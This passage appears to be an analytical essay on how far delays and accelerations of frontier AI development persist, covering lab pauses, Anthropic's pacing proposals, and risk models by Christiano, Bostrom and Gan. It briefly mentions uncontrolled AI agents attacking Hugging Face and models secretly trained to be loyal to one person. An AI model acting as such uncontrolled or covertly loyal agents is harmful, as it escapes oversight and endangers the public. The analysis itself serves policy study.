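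METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Losing two weeks reduces a year's progress by about 4 per cent, so anyone trying to measure that loss would first have to account for an increase in speed of about 100 per cent.

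Better records are possible. Both companies have agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and the evaluators could compare planned start dates with actual ones. OpenAI has published how the *perplexity* of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI wants other labs to do the same, so that everyone can use the figures to pace development. Regular perplexity figures from each lab would show an interruption much more directly than released models' test scores.

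### Pausing alone and pausing together

The labs don't expect a pause by one company to achieve much. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to stop training if its models became too powerful for it to control. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment for cases where it has no significant lead. It reasoned that if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. In June it said in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a coordinated one.

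In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what uncontrolled agents could do. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States.

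The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder's hope of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. The pauses so far fall far short of that. Even if every lab took part and every delay lasted in full, gaining one year would take about nine six-week delays. If half of each delay washed out, it would take 17 or 18.

A pause by one lab could still have a large effect if it persuades others to follow. Amodei describes this happening with other safety practices. Job candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, and those companies then take more interest in it. A pause might spread the same way. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.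 OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators.

OpenAI's pause may have influenced Anthropic. OpenAI paused in August, when Anthropic was saying it didn't need to, and a month later Amodei was arguing for a slowdown. But the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI's pause and was also one of Amodei's two reasons, so both companies may have been responding to the same event. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had already been discussing the subject for weeks when Amodei's essay appeared.

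A lab also gives up much less by endorsing a slower pace than by slowing down. Hours after Amodei announced the six-week delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits for everyone on how far AI should surpass humans, rather than a matching delay at OpenAI. OpenAI had already lost several weeks of its own, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks this made it easier for Anthropic to slow down, because Anthropic would lose less ground. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself. He argues that a lab can set a good example from second place.

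Governments have been harder to persuade. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In November the Trump administration was still encouraging companies to police themselves. There is little sign so far that Congress will pass something like Amodei's waiting period. If it does, and Anthropic's example helped persuade it, the total delay could exceed six weeks, which would put the persistence fraction above 1.

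### Whether a delay mirrors an acceleration

In the decay and feedback models, a small delay behaves exactly like a small gain. It shrinks as the field gets more chips and people, but stays the same length if AI supplies all the growth in research.

Competition between labs breaks this symmetry, because the first lab to reach the threshold sets the date. Suppose lab A would reach the threshold in June 2028 and lab B in September 2028.

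- If A speeds up by six months, the threshold date moves six months earlier.
- If A slows down by six months, B gets there first in September, and the date moves only three months later.
- If A stops for good, the date still moves only three months.

If the leading lab speeds up, the threshold arrives earlier by the full amount, but if it slows down, the delay can't exceed its lead, because the next lab would then get there first. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so one lab acting alone could delay the threshold by a few months at most. This limit is a better argument for coordination than anything in the record of the pauses. It also makes sense of Anthropic's decision to tie its commitment to having a significant lead. The limit is less strict if the next lab depends on the leader's work, because a delay at the leader then slows both.

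Every lab can also use a published discovery, and nobody can withdraw it. A pause at one lab doesn't spread in this way, and the lab keeps its notes, code and chips, so it can resume the training run where it stopped. A discovery therefore has a larger initial effect on the field, but that effect won't necessarily last. GPT-3 is still public, yet much of its head start has probably gone.

Anthropic held back Mythos, a finished model, from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. But Anthropic's researchers could use the model during those months, while customers, and rivals who might have learned from it, had to wait. The delay may therefore have reduced Anthropic's lead while hardly slowing its own research.

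A paused lab may also restart with an overhang of chips and ideas that accumulated during the pause. If its chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, it has about 15 per cent more chips after a six-week pause. A training run that would have taken 12 weeks then takes about ten and a half, so it finishes about four and a half weeks late instead of six.

Suppose Anthropic's run finishes four and a half weeks late, and the company has a 40 per cent chance of reaching some threshold first, about two years later, with a lead longer than the delay. If the delay doesn't fade, the threshold date moves back by a little under two weeks on average. If the delay halves in two years, the date moves back by about one week. The persistence fraction is between 0.15 and 0.3, which is lower than the estimate for GPT-3 mainly because another lab might reach the threshold first. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's August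 pause moves the date back by a few days at most.

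## What persistence changes in the risk calculation

A lab that speeds up AI may also make it safer, for example through its research or its influence on regulation. To weigh one against the other, we can express both as changes in the probability of catastrophe. The cost of the acceleration is then:

added risk = initial gain × persistence fraction × risk added per month

The first two numbers multiplied together give the months by which the threshold date moves earlier. The third is how much each of those months raises the chance of a catastrophe by leaving people less time to make AI safe and to prepare for it.

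The table applies this to a six-month gain. The figure of 0.1 percentage points a month is purely illustrative, and the last column uses an assumed total risk of 10 per cent.

| Persistence fraction | Threshold moves earlier by | Added risk, and benefit needed to break even | Benefit as a share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 0 points | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 months | 0.15 points | 1.5% |
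| 0.5 | 3 months | 0.3 points | 3% |
| 1 | 6 months | 0.6 points | 6% |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 0.9 points | 9% |

A lab leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged if its safety benefits lower that probability by as much as its speed raises it. If half of a six-month acceleration lasts, the lab has to remove 3 per cent of all the risk from AI to offset the risk the acceleration adds.

The risk per month is even less certain than the persistence fraction. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts. The group puts the risk of catastrophe in that period at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under strict regulation, which Gan treats as a 12-month pause. That is 2.9 percentage points a month,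 about 30 times the figure in the table, so a six-month gain that half lasts would add almost nine points. (Both probabilities are the group's judgments. Gan uses them as inputs and doesn't test them.)

The disagreement is smaller when measured as a share of the total risk. The illustrative 0.1 points is 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, and 2.9 points is about 4 per cent of a 75 per cent risk. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous should therefore see more harm in each lost month, but also more risk for a lab's safety work to remove.

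Christiano apparently wrote in a comment that the harm safety researchers do by speeding up AI is 1 to 10 per cent of the value of their work, and probably near the bottom of that range. A frontier lab can't assume that its own ratio of harm to value is that low, because building more capable AI is its main business.

### Time now and time later

By this formula, a gain that washes out completely adds no risk, but it still changes when people have time to prepare. Suppose a capability arrives in January 2027 instead of July, and the threshold comes in July 2031 either way. People have six months less to prepare before the capability arrives, but 54 months instead of 48 between the capability and the threshold, so the total preparation time is the same.

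In general, an initial gain of g months takes g months from the time before the capability. If the persistence fraction is f, then g(1 − f) months come back before the threshold. Let v be the risk that one early month of preparation removes, and suppose a later month removes k times as much. Then:

added risk = g × v × [1 − k(1 − f)]

If k is 1, this is the same as the simple formula. The acceleration leaves the risk unchanged when k = 1/(1 − f). The next table keeps the six-month gain and sets v at 0.1 points. A negative number means the acceleration lowers the risk.

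| Persistence fraction | Later months half as useful | Equally useful | Twice as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.15 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The zero in the last column is Christiano's example. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, so the net loss is zero if later years are worth twice as much. With full persistence, no time comes back, so the value of later months doesn't matter. If persistence is above 1, the acceleration also shortens the later period, so the loss is greater when later months are more valuable.

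Christiano thinks time later is worth significantly more than time now, because researchers can then study dangerous behaviour in systems that actually show it, and society invests more in safety as the danger gets closer. He thinks most of the safety community's work is less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he expects the average difference to be smaller. In his own research, for example, he had hoped that more ambitious methods than RLHF would start working on fairly small language models, but by his account he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

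He concludes that accelerating AI was probably good until around GPT-3 and has probably been bad since. He thinks the world would probably be in a better position if GPT-3 had appeared in 2010. But he also thinks it fairly likely that he will one day decide that even the 2023 acceleration was beneficial, because safety work in 2023 mattered so little compared with later work. If the fraction is one half, his view that the 2023 acceleration was harmful implies that later months are worth less than twice as much as months in 2023. That is far below tenfold, so his verdict depends heavily on the average.

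Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also expects safety research to be more productive later, because researchers have to work on AGI's predecessors until AGI exists. With AGI itself to study, he expects them to make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, before they run out of tractable problems. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it. This supports acceleration less than it seems to, because he considers only the interests of people alive today, who keep dying of disease and old age while they wait. Part of his reason for hurrying is to save those lives, so an acceleration could be worthwhile on his terms even if it made an AI catastrophe more likely.

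Gan's model mostly points the other way. It measures risk as *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe might happen, added up over time. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent. The value of a month's pause is:

value = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current AI system for another month. At the start of the 18 months, the value of a one-month pause is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117, because what researchers learn early makes every later model safer. Near the end, the system in use is already dangerous and there is little hazard left to reduce, so from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good.

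In Gan's scenario, waiting is clearly better only if two further conditions hold: safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and early knowledge loses much of its value on later models. If productivity triples but knowledge keeps its value, pausing at the start is still best. If half of the knowledge is also lost, the best time for a 12-month pause is just after month 9. Even then, the pause cuts the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45, so choosing the wrong date makes little difference.

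Gan and Christiano could both be right, because Gan's model covers only the last 18 months and Christiano was comparing such a period with much earlier years. The model also omits rapid growth in the safety field and the tenfold difference in value that Christiano suggests for much of the work. Together, their arguments suggest that the most valuable months come once AI systems resemble the dangerous ones but before the dangerous ones are in use.

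When a gain washes out, the time it gives back doesn't necessarily come in the most valuable years. In the decay model with a half-life of two years, a six-month gain gives back three months in the first two years but less than one month in the fifth and sixth years combined. If the threshold is six years away and only the last two years are especially valuable, time in those two years must be worth twice as much as earlier time for the acceleration to break even. If all the months given back were equally valuable, they would need to be worth only 14 per cent more than the months lost at the start.

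Institutions may also need the early time. A new regulator needs a law, a budget and trained staff, and a few extra months just before the threshold won't help much if it is still years from opening. How serious this is depends on what prompts politicians to start setting up the regulator. If they act only after seeing an impressive AI system, an early release starts the process early, and the regulator has more time before the threshold if the gain later washes out. Karnofsky similarly argues that politicians would have noticed AI later without ChatGPT. If the process was already under way for other reasons, the release doesn't speed it up, and the new capability arrives when the regulator is six months less ready.

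The time regained later is also time in which the new capability is in use. Bostrom warns that AI systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons, run swarms of autonomous drones, or raise tensions between countries enough to start a war. If an early capability adds 0.02 points of risk in each extra month, Christiano's later years must be 2.2 times as valuable as early ones to break even, rather than twice as valuable. This calculation counts only catastrophes, so it would leave out many possible harms, such as fraud or cyberattacks on hospitals. People would still suffer from them six months sooner, even if the threshold date never moved.

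### Whether the benefits wash out too

Suppose a lab has accelerated AI by six months and a quarter of that lasts, which adds 0.15 points to the risk according to the first table. The lab estimates that its safety work lowers the risk by 0.4 points, but this assumes that nobody else would have done the same work a little later. If only a quarter of that reduction lasts too, the safety work lowers the risk by 0.1 points, and the lab has raised the risk by 0.05 points overall.

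When the same fraction applies to both sides, it changes the size of the net effect but not whether the lab does good or harm. That still depends on comparing the lab's full acceleration of 0.6 points with its full benefit of 0.4. Washing out helps the lab's case only if a larger share of its benefits lasts than of its acceleration. In this example, more than 37.5 per cent of the benefits have to last.

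A lab that says its acceleration washes out should therefore apply the same reasoning to its safety lead, its influence and its research, and explain any difference. The dispute about RLHF shows how hard it is to be consistent. Habryka recalled people earlier defending RLHF research partly by saying that it might well not happen without them. But Christiano argued that the research had done little harm, partly because others would have done it anyway.

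Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, but that doing it early let researchers move on to the next safety problem before it mattered much to companies. This is a legitimate reason for the two fractions to differ. Its strength depends on how much researchers gained from the head start. They seem to have gained less than Christiano had hoped, since he admitted that the follow-up methods mostly didn't work yet.

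In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky named several benefits that only a competitive frontier lab can provide. One is developing safety measures cheap enough for other companies to adopt. But the cheaper and more useful a measure is, the more likely a rival would soon have developed it. Measures that customers don't ask for are more likely to depend on one lab. One might be a defence against someone secretly training a model to be loyal to them, since customers would have trouble telling whether a product had it.

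He also expects a responsible lab to attract good recruits, which puts pressure on competitors to become more responsible. This influence lasts only while ambitious researchers want to work at the lab, and most of them want to be near the frontier. The lab may therefore have to keep accelerating AI progress to keep its influence, and each new acceleration has its own downside.

A third benefit is evidence about the risks of powerful models. If another lab would have had a similar model six months later, the public gets this evidence at most six months early, unless the other lab would have kept the evidence secret.

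A safety lead, one large enough to let a lab slow down and be careful at the threshold, is especially likely to wash out. Other labs matched o1 within months, so a lead in 2026 is weak evidence of who will be ahead in 2030.

Some benefits might outlast the acceleration. Far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so others may take longer to make the same safety discovery. A chip shortage pulls capabilities back to trend but leaves existing laws in place. Other benefits might fade before the acceleration does. A safety method may stop working on later models, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with part of its commitment to pause.

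### Adding up the effects of many labs

Suppose five labs each do a fifth of the field's research, and if any one left, the others would take up nine-tenths of its work. Each lab can correctly say that its departure would reduce the field's research by only 2 per cent. These effects add up to 10 per cent, but if all five labs left, all of the research would stop. Each estimate assumes that the other four labs stay and replace most of the lost work, so adding the estimates doesn't give the effect of all five leaving.

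Conjecture made a similar objection to safety researchers, arguing that if they all relied on this excuse, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

Estimates can also give one cause too much credit. When Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was worth $10 billion of AI investment, Christiano pointed to many other things that could also explain that investment, including OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer. He wrote that all of these together can explain only 100 per cent of the variation in investment.

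He later added a correction that loosens this limit. The squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves, because some raise investment while others lower it. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since √(100 × 10²) = 100. Each would then explain 1 per cent of the variation, so a $10 billion effect from ChatGPT is more plausible than it first seemed.

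One way to divide a total among labs is to remove them one at a time, credit each with the change its departure makes, and average over every possible order. If any one of three labs would have brought the threshold forward by 12 months on its own, and having more than one makes no further difference, then only the last departure changes the date. Each lab is last in a third of the orders, so its average share is four of the 12 months. At 0.1 points of risk a month, each lab is responsible for 0.4 points, although the risk would be the same if only one of them left.

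The order can matter a great deal. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three racing labs produce a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, against 6 per cent if they all follow the speed limit that is best for them jointly. They go faster for two reasons. They are competing for a commercial prize, and each ignores the harm its speed could do to the others. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each lab first takes the harm to the others into account, the prize explains only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent, which is a way of sharing out the gap and doesn't predict what either change would achieve alone. (The risk at full speed and the pace of the race are both inputs to the model.)

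A lab can also add more than its share of the risk. In the same model, two labs produce a risk of 53 per cent, and a third raises it to 75 per cent because all three race harder. But the third lab brings its own chips and takes none from the other two, so the model leaves out replacement. A real lab probably falls between this case and the case of the five labs whose work others would mostly take up.

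A lab deciding whether to leave or slow down alone needs to estimate the effect of its own choice, including how its rivals respond, while a government deciding whether to limit every lab needs to estimate the total effect of all the labs. Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down. In the model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as it would need to remove under a common rule.

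A decision can also fall between these two cases if similar people tend to make the same choice. An early investor in Anthropic has argued that the company would easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. But the investor accepted that criticism of the investment is fair under *functional decision theory*, which tells people to choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons the way they do. Other funders worried about AI had taken a similar approach, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. Even if any one of these investors was easy to replace, the whole group might have been hard to replace in 2021, when few other people believed in such companies.

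Someone who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic replied that they didn't endorse using this theory. They guessed that people's decisions depend on each other too little for it to make much difference. They had declined mainly to avoid endorsing Anthropic's plans and becoming biased in its favour. Another commenter suggested that people's values and attitudes to risk differ so much that almost nobody's reasoning is similar enough to count.

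Karnofsky replies that other labs' choices are hardly correlated with his. He agrees that in cases like littering, where everyone would prefer a different outcome, people should consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. But many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down, and his leaving would not make them more likely to leave.

This is a good answer to the claim that he should reason as if every lab would stop when his did. It answers Conjecture less completely, because Conjecture was talking about people who share his worries. Karnofsky estimated that progress would slow slightly if all of them stayed away, but that estimate was for 2025, and the same group had more influence when the field was small. In a forum debate, one participant argued that concern about catastrophic risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the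 movement had probably done more harm than good if it was responsible for them. Others replied that anyone who counts the three labs as harms must count the movement's benefits just as broadly. They thought that without the movement, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding of them.
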